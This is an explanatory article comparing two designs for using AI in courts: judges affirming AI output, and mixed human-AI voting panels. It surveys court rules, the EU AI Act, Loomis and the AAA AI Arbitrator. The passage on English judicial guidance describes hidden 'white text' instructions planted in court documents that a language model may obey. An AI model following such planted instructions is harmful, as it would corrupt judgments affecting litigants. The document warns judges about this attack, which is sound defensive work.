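# Human affirmation and mixed human-AI panels in court decisions

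## What are the two designs?

Courts have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in work that affects the outcome of cases, and they have to decide how much legal force an AI system's conclusion carries. Under one design, the *affirmation design*, an AI system's output has no legal effect until a human judge approves it, and the judge may change or reject it. Engineers call the general pattern a "human in the loop". Courts in several countries already work this way. Under the other design, the *mixed panel*, an AI system has a vote that counts alongside those of one or more human judges. The mixed panel is mainly a proposal.

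### What a judge does

A judge in a contested case finds the facts from documents and witnesses, applies the law to them, explains how the facts and the law lead to a result, and issues a binding order. The parties must obey the order, and the state will enforce it if they do not. An expert's opinion on the same dispute may be just as correct, but nobody has to obey it. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, made the same point in a speech covered in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, describing a judgment as public power held by someone who has sworn an oath, owes the parties reasons, and answers to the appeal courts.

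In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher court to look at the decision again. Appeal judges seldom hear the witnesses again. They generally work from the file and the first judge's reasons, look for mistakes, and uphold the decision, change it or send the case back. If the reasons do not reflect how the first judge reached the result, the appeal court has much less to examine.

Judges spend much of their day on other work, and that work creates the demand for AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes the situation in Brazil, where Ferrari is a federal judge. Brazilian courts had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023. Each judge closes over 2,000 cases a year on average, or roughly 8.6 final rulings per working day, and many of the files differ in only a few details.

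### Risk scores and language models

In court, "AI" can mean two quite different tools. A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or commit another offence. Two prominent American examples are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS, a commercial product from Equivant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on such tools and concluded that most of those in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The PSA is typical. Its designers appear to have weighted nine factors using logistic regression, a standard way to measure how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome, and then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest a similar weighted sum.

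Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), in which the judge has more information than the tool but is also easier to distract. U stands for things that a judge can notice but the tool has no field for, such as an expression of remorse. The term ε stands for noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness, which may sway the judge while predicting little or nothing.

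The raw result is a probability, but a court needs a category, so someone must choose a cut-off and decide, for example, whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as high risk. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who would reoffend, but it also labels more people who would not. The choice depends on how a society weighs one mistake against the other, which no statistical method can settle.

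The scores are moderately good. An earlier systematic review of six pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found "area under the curve" values between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.70 means that, given one person who later reoffended and one who did not, the tool will give the first a higher score about seven times in ten.

A *language model* is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting likely words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains to judges in England and Wales that public chatbots do not draw their answers from authoritative databases, and that the most likely combination of words is not necessarily the most accurate answer. The process also involves chance,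 so the same request can produce different text each time.

The best-known fault of language models is "hallucination", which means producing plausible but false text. Chandrachud gave two Indian examples. A trial court in Andhra Pradesh based its decision on four invented Supreme Court rulings, and a tribunal attributed made-up passages to real judgments. He thought the second kind was much more dangerous, because anyone can find out in half a minute that a case does not exist, but a casual check will not catch a false paragraph attributed to a real one.

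A language model can summarise a file, answer questions about it, propose a result and write reasons for it, whereas a risk score does one narrow job. Some courts earlier tried to generate decisions from patterns in their past rulings, but Ferrari and colleagues note that courts have increasingly abandoned those tools as language models have become available. Machine-written judgments and reasoned votes by machines are now a practical question mainly because of language models.

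### From clerical help to sole decision

The Supreme Court of Victoria describes a spectrum from AI assisting judges to AI replacing them. We can mark six points on it.

The least intrusive role for AI is clerical help. Judges in England and Wales have piloted AI for transcription, redaction and building chronologies, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Singapore's courts have experimented with Harvey, a legal AI product, to support people without a lawyer in the Small Claims Tribunals. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association describes it as practical support for the parties, not a replacement for the tribunal's decision.

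The next role is summary and analysis. This already gives the AI system some influence on the outcome, because the judge may never see what a summary leaves out. The role after that is recommendation, where the system proposes a result, such as "detain" or "the claim succeeds". A draft judgment also supplies the reasons and is ready for signature. Ferrari and colleagues report that software in some Chinese courts generates such drafts.

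The last two roles are casting a vote and deciding alone. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, opens with an example of deciding alone. A 2019 press report said that an Estonian team was designing an AI system to rule on claims of €7,000 or less, with appeals to a human judge. The report described a plan and is not evidence that such a court ever sat. The essay also sets out the hybrid arrangements then under discussion. In one, the AI system assists the judge like a permanent law clerk. In another, it decides minor cases first and a human hears the appeals. A third combines the two. None of them has a human and a machine voting on the same case, which suggests that the mixed panel had received little attention.

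Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon of Singapore has argued that the case for AI weakens as its work comes closer to judgment. The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) reports his view that the case is strongest for acquiring information, more qualified for analysing it or proposing outcomes, and weakest for formulating the reasons. By that ordering, a draft judgment calls for more caution than a recommendation without reasons, even though a human judge makes the final decision in both cases.

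The legal distinction between the two designs is whether AI drafts a decision or votes on it. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* discusses a case in which Judge Ingrid Opperman of South Africa separated AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance". The affirmation design covers every assistant role, while a mixed panel makes AI a decision-maker by giving it a vote.

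### The designs defined

Four questions distinguish the designs.

| | Affirmation design | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first? | Usually the AI system; the judge then reviews its output | Human and AI judges each reach a conclusion, together or in an order that the panel's rules fix |
| Who must agree? | The human judge | Enough members of the panel to satisfy its voting rule |
| What happens on disagreement? | The human judge's view prevails | The votes decide, and a human judge can lose |
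| Whose name is on the judgment? | The human judge's | The panel's; the rules must settle who signs for the AI judge |

*Output* here means whatever an AI system gives the court on a case, from a score to a full draft. *Affirmation* is the human judge's approval of that output, and an *override* is the judge's rejection of it in favour of another result. An *AI judge* is an AI system whose conclusion counts as a vote or a decision and not only as advice.

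England and Wales has a clear official version of the affirmation design. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 9 October 2026, commits the courts to AI that supports judicial decisions and does not replace them. Rose quotes the central rule that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" anything an AI tool contributes to judicial work, and stays fully accountable for it. American judges who receive a risk score are in much the same position, because the score is advice and the judge makes the decision.

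The definition doesn't specify how closely the judge must review the output. A judge affirms it whether they read the whole file and test the draft against it or sign after two minutes. Under the English rule, the judge should verify the output, but the signature doesn't show whether they did.

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and took full personal responsibility for the text. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes his explanation that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, which made the text easy to check. A judge who opens a draft before reading the file lacks that knowledge, but using AI this way would save the most time.

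A mixed panel can decide a case without the human judges' approval. How much power the humans lose depends on the size of the panel and the voting rule. But if the panel has one human and one AI judge, and the human always wins a tie, the AI's vote can never change the result, so the panel is in effect an affirmation design.

### An unpaid invoice

Suppose a joiner bills a café £4,800 for shelving. The café refuses to pay in full because two of the units arrived warped. The joiner points to the written terms, which require complaints within seven days; the café complained on the tenth day. The court decides on the documents, without a hearing. If it decides wrongly, one side loses money that a later order can return.

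Under the affirmation design, a language model reads the file, proposes that the café pay the full £4,800, and drafts a judgment based on the seven-day term. The draft does not account for an email in which the joiner agreed to accept the late complaint. If the judge finds the email, she overrides the draft, reduces the sum to £3,600, and signs her own reasons. If she signs the draft without opening the email, the judgment is still hers, and the café owes £4,800.

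In a mixed panel, two human judges and one AI judge decide the same case by majority. The AI judge votes for £4,800, but both human judges have read the email and vote for £3,600, so the café pays £3,600. The human judges don't have to correct the AI judge's reasoning or notice the flaw in it, because their two votes are enough. If one of them had also missed the email, the café would have had to pay £4,800 by two votes to one, even though the only panel member who had read the file properly voted for £3,600.

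### Detention before trial

A second defendant, a 22-year-old man charged with burglary, has more at stake because the prosecutor asks the court to hold him in jail until trial. He has one earlier conviction and has missed one court date. Detaining him wrongly would take months from him that no later order could give back, and releasing him wrongly could harm someone else.

A risk tool uses the defendant's age, charge and record to estimate a 38% chance that he will fail to appear or offend again. That is above the 35% cut-off, so the tool labels him high risk and recommends detention. His lawyer produces a hospital letter showing that he missed the earlier court date because he was in surgery, but the tool has no field for the letter. Under the affirmation design, the judge makes the decision. She can give the letter full weight, treat a score three points above the cut-off as marginal,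 and release him on condition that he reports to the police each week. She can also accept the recommendation and detain him.

Suppose a panel has two human judges and one AI judge, and the human judges disagree about the letter, one voting for release and the other for detention. The AI judge then decides whether the defendant goes to jail. If the AI judge is the risk tool given a vote, the three-point margin counts as a full vote for detention, and whoever set the cut-off at 35% has in effect decided the case in advance. An AI judge built on a language model could at least read the hospital letter, though it might misread it. As Chandrachud described them, India's draft court regulations of June 2026 prohibit using AI to assess a person's risk for bail, which would exclude the risk tool from both designs.

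## Where must a judge already approve what an AI produces?

Several countries already have rules that keep a human judge in charge of whatever AI contributes to a case. Some require the judge to check the AI's output, and others bar AI from particular tasks, such as weighing evidence or choosing a sentence. Duties to tell the parties about the use of AI vary widely, and few rules set a penalty for a judge who approves an output without checking it.

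### England and Wales

The position statement of October 2026 requires a judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, from a full draft judgment to a list of dates. A judge can review a draft by reading it, but to verify it she has to check it against a source such as the case file or a law report.

The statement also limits what a judge may approve. Legal Cheek quotes a rule that AI tools may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. Scottish Legal News' *England* includes the assessment of evidence in the same ban. It is unclear whether a judge may approve a full draft judgment produced by AI, because the draft contains reasons, and a judge could verify every line and still have let the software do the reasoning.

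The difficulty disappears if the judge decides first. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports an example from a speech by Birss. Judges sometimes have to publish a judgment without identifying the parties, particularly in family cases. The judge writes the judgment as usual, an AI tool suggests changes to hide people's identities, and the judge can use or ignore them.

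The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary addressed the position statement to senior judges who work with officials on adopting AI. Its October 2025 guidance sets out the duties of individual judges and also applies to clerks and judicial assistants. Under it, judges must always read the underlying documents. In the unpaid invoice case, a judge who signed the draft without opening the joiner's email would break the guidance, even if the draft were entirely accurate.

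The guidance warns judges about "white text", meaning instructions that someone hides in a document, for example by typing them in white on a white background. A person won't see these instructions, but a language model will read them and may follow them. A judge who has read the file can still notice that the output doesn't fit the evidence.

English judges don't generally have to tell the parties that they used AI, for example to summarise a witness statement. Under the guidance, they need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Witnesses may soon face a stricter rule. On 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that witnesses of fact certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, and that experts declare any AI use that affected the substance of their reports. The law firm Gowling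 WLG summarises the recommendations in *AI In Court* (2026). The Council's remit did not include AI use by judges.

The English controls mainly govern which tools judges use. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no access to the web. A steering group under the lead AI judge checks each new product or use for legal, ethical and security problems before it can go ahead, and receives any later concerns. According to Rose, the pilots also tested how much human checking the tools need. The guidance sets no penalty for a judge who checks too little.

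### Courts in other countries

New York State's courts also require judges and staff to carefully review and revise AI-generated content, use only approved tools and complete training, according to *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* by CADE, a digital-policy project. The policy probably means only that judges should correct whatever needs correcting, although "revise", taken literally, would stop a judge from adopting a good draft unchanged.

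A circular from Morocco's Supreme Council of the Judiciary gives judges a more specific task. They must check every law, reference and precedent that an AI tool produces against official sources, according to iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*. That check would have exposed the four invented rulings in the Andhra Pradesh case, but not the omission in the café example, where the draft cites a genuine contract term but leaves out an email.

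Other courts reserve some tasks for people. In September 2026, Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, adopted joint guidelines on generative AI. Under these guidelines, AI may support some tasks but may not replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*). The Supreme Court of Victoria allows approved tools to produce summaries and chronologies, but under its guidelines these are no substitute for reading or listening to the evidence (The Lawyer Mag, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*).

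Two Indian High Courts go beyond requiring a judge's approval and bar AI from some tasks altogether. The Gujarat High Court bans AI from drafting orders and from sentencing but permits it for research and "support in drafting", according to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*. Courts may find it hard to distinguish drafting from support in drafting. The article points out that even a request to improve a judgment's language can change its meaning. The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for its district courts bars AI from any part in reaching findings or orders. Courts there must record each use of an AI tool, and anyone who breaks the policy risks disciplinary action. The national draft regulations of June 2026 would also ban AI risk assessment for bail.

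Brazil combines the two approaches. In Resolution 615/2025, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, allows judges to use language models as support. A judge must guide, interpret, verify and review what the model produces, and remains fully responsible for the decision. The Council also bans some tools even if a judge checks their output. Courts may not use a system whose results people cannot review or change, or one that predicts reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour to justify a decision. An American-style risk score would probably fall under the second ban.

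A Brazilian judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it in the text. Either way, the court's internal system must automatically record the use so that the court can compile statistics and carry out audits. An auditor could therefore find out which judges rely on AI most, even if the parties never learn that it was used in their case.

Under a December 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, AI may not replace judges, however advanced it becomes, and its results may serve only as a reference. Judges make the decision and bear responsibility for it. They may decline the software's help or stop using it at any point. The opinion encourages courts to use AI to help prepare documents, but it does not require judges to verify drafts line by line.

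UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts in December 2025. Their fifteen principles include human oversight and transparency. No court has to follow them, but countries without their own rules can use them as a starting point.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates AI tools according to their use. It classes some uses as "high-risk", which imposes duties on both the supplier and the organisation that uses the tool. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to specific facts. They also include similar help in arbitration and other private dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

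Article 6, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, exempts some tools on the Annex III list from the high-risk class. A tool can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished, provided it poses no significant risk of harm. A system that profiles individuals cannot qualify, so a score that predicts one defendant's behaviour would stay in the high-risk class.

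The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. A system that drafts decisions in small claims is high-risk and cannot qualify for an exemption, because it is so close to the decision. Systems that transcribe hearings, or that build a chronology from the evidence without analysing it, fall outside the high-risk class.

It also matters whether the judge writes her decision before the tool is used. Suppose the judge in the invoice case writes her own decision, and a tool then compares it with the file and points out that she has not dealt with the joiner's email. The Service Desk treats such a tool as exempt if it only identifies the gap, without suggesting what she should conclude. A tool that drafts the decision before she starts is high-risk.

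Human review alone does not remove a tool from the high-risk class. The Service Desk gives the example of a system that recommends whether a court should accept a claim for hearing. Even if court staff check every recommendation, the exemptions for procedural or preparatory tasks do not apply.

Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also help them stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. For some uses of biometric identification, the Act requires two people to confirm a match. Article 26 requires the court, as the user, to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

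A judge could have all these powers and never use them. Unlike the English rule, Articles 14 and 26 do not require a judge to approve each output before it takes effect. The nearest equivalent is Recital 61, under which final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they cannot create a duty on their own. An AI judge with a casting vote would be hard to reconcile with the recital, but the Act's list of prohibited practices does not mention such a judge.

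The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Until then, a court in the EU can introduce a drafting tool without following Article 14.

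The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations that use AI must take measures to support their employees' understanding of it, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. A court could comply by offering judges a course, even if some of them learned little from it.

### Scores that decide in practice

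Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for some contracts, and for laws that permit such decisions with safeguards. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid this rule by having a person sign each decision.

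The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that way out in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

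The Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to because it had not refused the loan.

The ruling concerned a lender, so applying it to judges requires a further inference. If judges almost always signed whatever a drafting tool proposed, a losing party could argue that the tool had made the decision. That argument would face obstacles, because data protection authorities have no power to supervise courts when they act judicially, and a separate EU directive covers personal data in criminal cases.

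The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had faced a similar question about risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said the car had been used in a drive-by shooting, but Loomis denied taking part. A report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by supervision.

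Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process for three reasons. He said that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that the scores relied on data about groups although he had a right to an individualized sentence, and that the tool took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis's sentence met this test because the trial judge had given such reasons and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

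The court also required every report that contains the scores to include a written warning for judges. The warning must state, among other things, that the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as high risk too often.

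Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may *consider* a score but may not *rely* on it. The distinction is hard to observe in practice. Suppose Wisconsin's rule applied to the 22-year-old with the 38% score. A judge who wanted to detain him could cite his earlier conviction and the missed court date, and nobody could tell from her reasons whether she would have released him if the score had been 20%.

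### The AAA AI Arbitrator

A private organisation has turned the affirmation design into a complete procedure. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) administers arbitrations, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Its AI Arbitrator initially handles construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) and American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) describe these steps:

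1. Both parties agree to use the AI Arbitrator. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
3. The AI system summarises each party's submissions. The parties check the summaries and can give feedback on them.
4. The AI system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, with references to the documents.
5. A human arbitrator, whom the AAA has trained to review such drafts, examines the draft and changes it where necessary.
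6. The human arbitrator signs the award and issues it. Only then does it bind the parties.

Having the parties check the summaries is a safeguard that the court rules above lack. If the joiner and the café had used this procedure, the café could have noticed that the summary left out the email and asked for a correction before the AI system drafted anything.

The parties never see the draft award, so they cannot check it. If the summary mentioned the email but the draft gave it no weight, only the human arbitrator could correct that. The parties also cannot compare the draft with the final award to see how much the arbitrator changed.

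The American Arbitration Association makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI system's mistakes. It reports from its own early testing that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but it gives no figure for errors. The savings come partly from arbitrators spending less time, so it would help to know how long they spend on each draft.

Unlike a court's procedure, this one requires both parties' consent. The construction company and its customer can choose the AI Arbitrator because it is cheap, and either can refuse it. A defendant facing detention cannot refuse the court's procedure, so a court that uses AI needs some justification other than the parties' agreement.

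### Disclosure and penalties compared

| Rule | What the human decision-maker must do | Do the parties find out? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Read the documents; review, verify and approve each output | Judges have no general duty to tell them | The guidance sets no penalty |
| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | Guide, interpret, verify and review | The judge may choose to mention AI in the decision; the court logs its use | Audits can reveal misuse |
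| China, 2022 opinion | Make the decision and treat AI results only as a reference | Courts should explain what their tools do | The opinion sets no specific penalty |
| Kerala High Court policy, 2025 | Reach findings and orders without AI | Courts keep a record of each use | Disciplinary action is possible |
| UNESCO guidelines, 2025 | Keep humans in charge of decisions | Courts should be open about their use of AI | None, because the guidelines are voluntary |
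| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversee the system, with power to reject its output | The court must inform individuals if a high-risk system helps to decide about them | Fines are possible; each country decides how far they apply to public bodies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | People have a right to information about solely automated decisions | Fines are possible, but regulators cannot supervise judicial work |
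| *State v. Loomis* | Give independent reasons for the sentence | The score and the warnings appear in the sentencing report | The defendant can appeal |
| AAA AI Arbitrator | Review the draft, revise it if necessary and sign | Yes, since both parties must agree | The arbitrator is responsible; the AAA's explanations name no penalty |

Disclosure affects whether anyone can enforce the other duties. In England, the café would probably never learn that software had drafted the judgment against it, so it would have no particular reason to ask whether the judge had read the email. Loomis knew about his scores and could challenge them, although he lost. Brazil's log lets the courts look for judges who use AI heavily, but it does not help a party contest a single decision.

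Penalties are weakest for the most likely breach, which is a judge approving a plausible draft after a quick look. Kerala's disciplinary rule, the clearest threat to an individual, punishes prohibited use of AI. Proving that a judge in England had signed a permitted tool's output without verifying it would require knowing what the tool produced, what the judge opened, and what she changed.

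## Why require a human judge to affirm the output?

Court rules that require judges to approve an AI system's output seldom include a reason. Judges and legal scholars have offered at least five reasons of principle: legal authority, the right to an independent tribunal, the duty to give honest reasons, human dignity, and the need to keep the law open to change. These would still matter if an AI system made fewer mistakes than the average judge. They are good reasons to have human judges take part in every decision, but weaker reasons to require a human judge to approve every output, because a mixed human-AI panel would also serve some of these principles, and a judge who signs without reading would serve very few.

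A human judge can take part in a decision without controlling it. If two human judges and one AI judge decide by majority, every result needs at least one human vote, but the AI judge breaks any tie between the humans. With one human and two AI judges, the AI judges could outvote the human.

### Legal authority

The argument from legal authority has three steps:

1. A judgment binds the parties because the state has given its maker the power to decide.
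2. The state gives that power to people it appoints under its laws, and an AI system holds no such appointment.
3. An AI output therefore binds nobody until an appointed judge adopts it.

Germany's constitution, for example, entrusts judicial power to the courts and not to AI, as researchers at the University of Münster point out, citing Article 92. They are studying the predictions about offenders that German courts need when they consider suspending a prison sentence or releasing someone early. They warn that the courts' monopoly on decisions is in danger if hard-to-understand AI recommendations largely shape the outcome, even if a judge still signs the order.

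According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an advisory committee of New York's courts concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. Drafting is easy to separate from judgment when the judge has already decided and wants help with the wording, but much harder to separate when the AI's draft already contains a result.

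The obvious objection is that the law created this power and could give it to a machine. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require changes to the American federal and state constitutions, but he thinks they could be made if the technology proved good enough. On this view, the argument describes what courts may do today but doesn't show that a legislature would be wrong to appoint an AI judge. A defender of human judges can reply that appointment involves more than giving someone a title, since a judge goes through a selection process, swears an oath and can lose her office. But a state could also test software before appointing it and remove it if it performed badly.

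Under existing law, this reason clearly favours affirmation, because a court that needs three judges would have only two if the third were an AI system. But a statute authorising mixed panels, with a constitutional amendment where necessary, would remove the objection. The affirming judge would also need to do very little to satisfy this legal requirement, because a hasty signature binds the parties as firmly as a careful one.

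### An independent tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) gives people the right to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It doesn't specify that the tribunal must be human. The argument that it should be human starts from the requirement of independence, which means that judges must be free from pressure by the government, the parties and anyone else with an interest in the result. An AI system reflects its supplier's choices about training data, cut-offs and updates. Whoever controls those choices could influence thousands of cases without contacting a judge. A human judge who is free to reject the output is therefore needed to protect the parties from that influence.

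Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, prefers a separate state system to one bought from private companies, because buying one would make the judiciary dependent on them. It recognises that a state system has a similar problem, since the executive usually controls the funding. It also insists that judges must never be compelled to use AI or to adopt its proposals. The legal scholar Winter worries more broadly that, as advanced AI takes over decisions that people used to make by intuition, judges could lose some of their independence, which would weaken the separation of powers.

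Human judges face these pressures too. Governments often appoint them and nearly always pay them, and legal systems manage the risk with safeguards such as secure tenure. Courts could devise similar safeguards for software, such as publishing its test results and preventing anyone from changing it during a case.

Affirmation is an unreliable safeguard by itself. If judges sign almost every draft, affirmation does little to limit the supplier's influence on judgments. Court managers could also pressure judges to affirm by counting each judge's overrides and asking those with the most to explain themselves. Affirmation protects independence only if a judge can reject an output without repercussions.

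A mixed panel faces a stricter test of independence than a court that uses AI only for drafts, which can rely partly on the independence of its human judges. A human judge who owned shares in the joiner's business would have to withdraw from the invoice case, even though her two colleagues could outvote her. By the same standard, an AI judge could not sit if its supplier had an interest in the result, so a mixed panel would need formal guarantees of the AI judge's independence.

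### Reasons the judge actually holds

Courts owe the losing party reasons, and according to one argument, those must be the reasons that led to the decision. If a judge decides for one reason and publishes another, the party cannot answer the real reason and an appeal court examines the wrong one. A language model can write reasons that fit a result, but the text may not describe how the system reached that result. The decision and its justification must therefore come from someone who reasoned from the facts and the law to the result.

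The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from merely behaving as the rule requires. A pupil who copies the right answers from a classmate behaves in accordance with arithmetic without doing any arithmetic. On this argument, a machine that produces a perfect judgment likewise behaves as the law requires without following the law.

The duty to give reasons also restrains judges. A judge who finds she cannot justify a result in law has to abandon it. That restraint weakens if software can write a respectable justification for either side in a few seconds.

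The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, recommends that AI outputs never be binding and that the reasons for every judicial decision be the judge's own. This is stricter than requiring affirmation. A judge can make someone else's reasons her own, as judges do with their clerks' drafts, but only if she has tested them and would defend them. When Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, he already knew the answer. A judge who signs the café draft without opening the email hasn't tested its reasons, so they are not her own.

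Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that even conscientious human judges give the kind of explanation this argument requires. Her objection concerns what she calls normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. It does not depend on judges being biased or secretive.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The judge deciding whether to detain the 22-year-old knows that he missed court because he was in surgery, but she isn't sure how to read the law on detention. She thinks there is a 60% chance that any missed date counts against him and a 40% chance that only a deliberate absence does. She also believes that wrongly detaining him would be three times as bad as wrongly releasing him. If a wrongful release counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from releasing him and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2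 from detaining him. She therefore releases him and writes that only a deliberate absence counts, even though she thinks that reading is less likely to be correct.

Her decision is rational and her published reason is respectable, but that reason does not fully explain why she released him. An accurate explanation would have to include her doubts and how much weight she gave to each of the two mistakes. Cox concludes that the demand for such explanations gives no reason to prefer a human judge to a machine.

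This weakens the argument for human judges but does not defeat it. The judge in the example could explain her doubts if an appeal court required it, and she understands what is at stake in both readings. Cox's point is about the reasons in published opinions, and it does not show that a language model's stated reasons are any closer to the process that produced its answer.

A mixed panel can satisfy much of this requirement. With two human judges and one AI judge, at least one human is always in the majority and can write reasons she believes. The difficult case is when the human judges disagree. If the AI judge then votes for detention, the defendant receives one judge's sincere reasons for detaining him, but those reasons failed to persuade the only other human on the panel.

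### Dignity and trading places

Lefley argues in *AI in the Courtroom* that human dignity should guide how courts interpret Article 6, and that dignity includes protection from dehumanisation. Farooqui also defends such a right in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026), starting from the long tradition of entrusting disputes to people. The tradition alone is weak evidence for the right, since until recently there was no alternative to human judges.

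In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who detains a man accused of burglary is subject to the same burglary law and could, in principle, be in his position. Because an AI system cannot go to jail or lose its savings, they conclude that a legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

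Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are concerned with whether the judge and the defendant have equal standing under the law, not with whether the judge feels kinship with the defendant. A critic might object that she may feel none, since a well-paid judge is very unlikely to face a burglary charge, but their argument doesn't require her to. The value of equal standing is still open to question, because some defendants would sensibly choose a machine over a fellow citizen if the machine wrongly detained fewer people.

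Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks a machine's decision may even be better for a person's dignity than a human's. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, quotes his argument at length in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. In a busy criminal or welfare court, Huq writes, a powerful stranger may rank you in a few minutes, discuss your failings in public, and decide against you out of dislike. A machine's impersonal decision would spare you that. He also expects that what seems dehumanising to people today will seem ordinary to their children.

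Huq's reply has some force against the idea that a human hearing is automatically respectful, since judges with caseloads like those in Brazil have little time to treat anyone with dignity. The reply has less force against Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose argument is about who may hold power over whom, regardless of how the defendant feels about the hearing.

Neither design necessarily satisfies these arguments. If a judge spends two minutes on the file before affirming a detention order, the defendant gets hardly more human attention than if a machine had decided alone. Two human judges who discuss his hospital letter give him much more, even if an AI judge sits with them. But if they disagree and the AI judge votes to detain him, he goes to jail on the deciding vote of something that can never be in his position. A panel could avoid this by counting the AI judge's vote only when it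 favours release. No such rule could work in the invoice case, because any vote that helps the joiner harms the café.

### Keeping the law open to change

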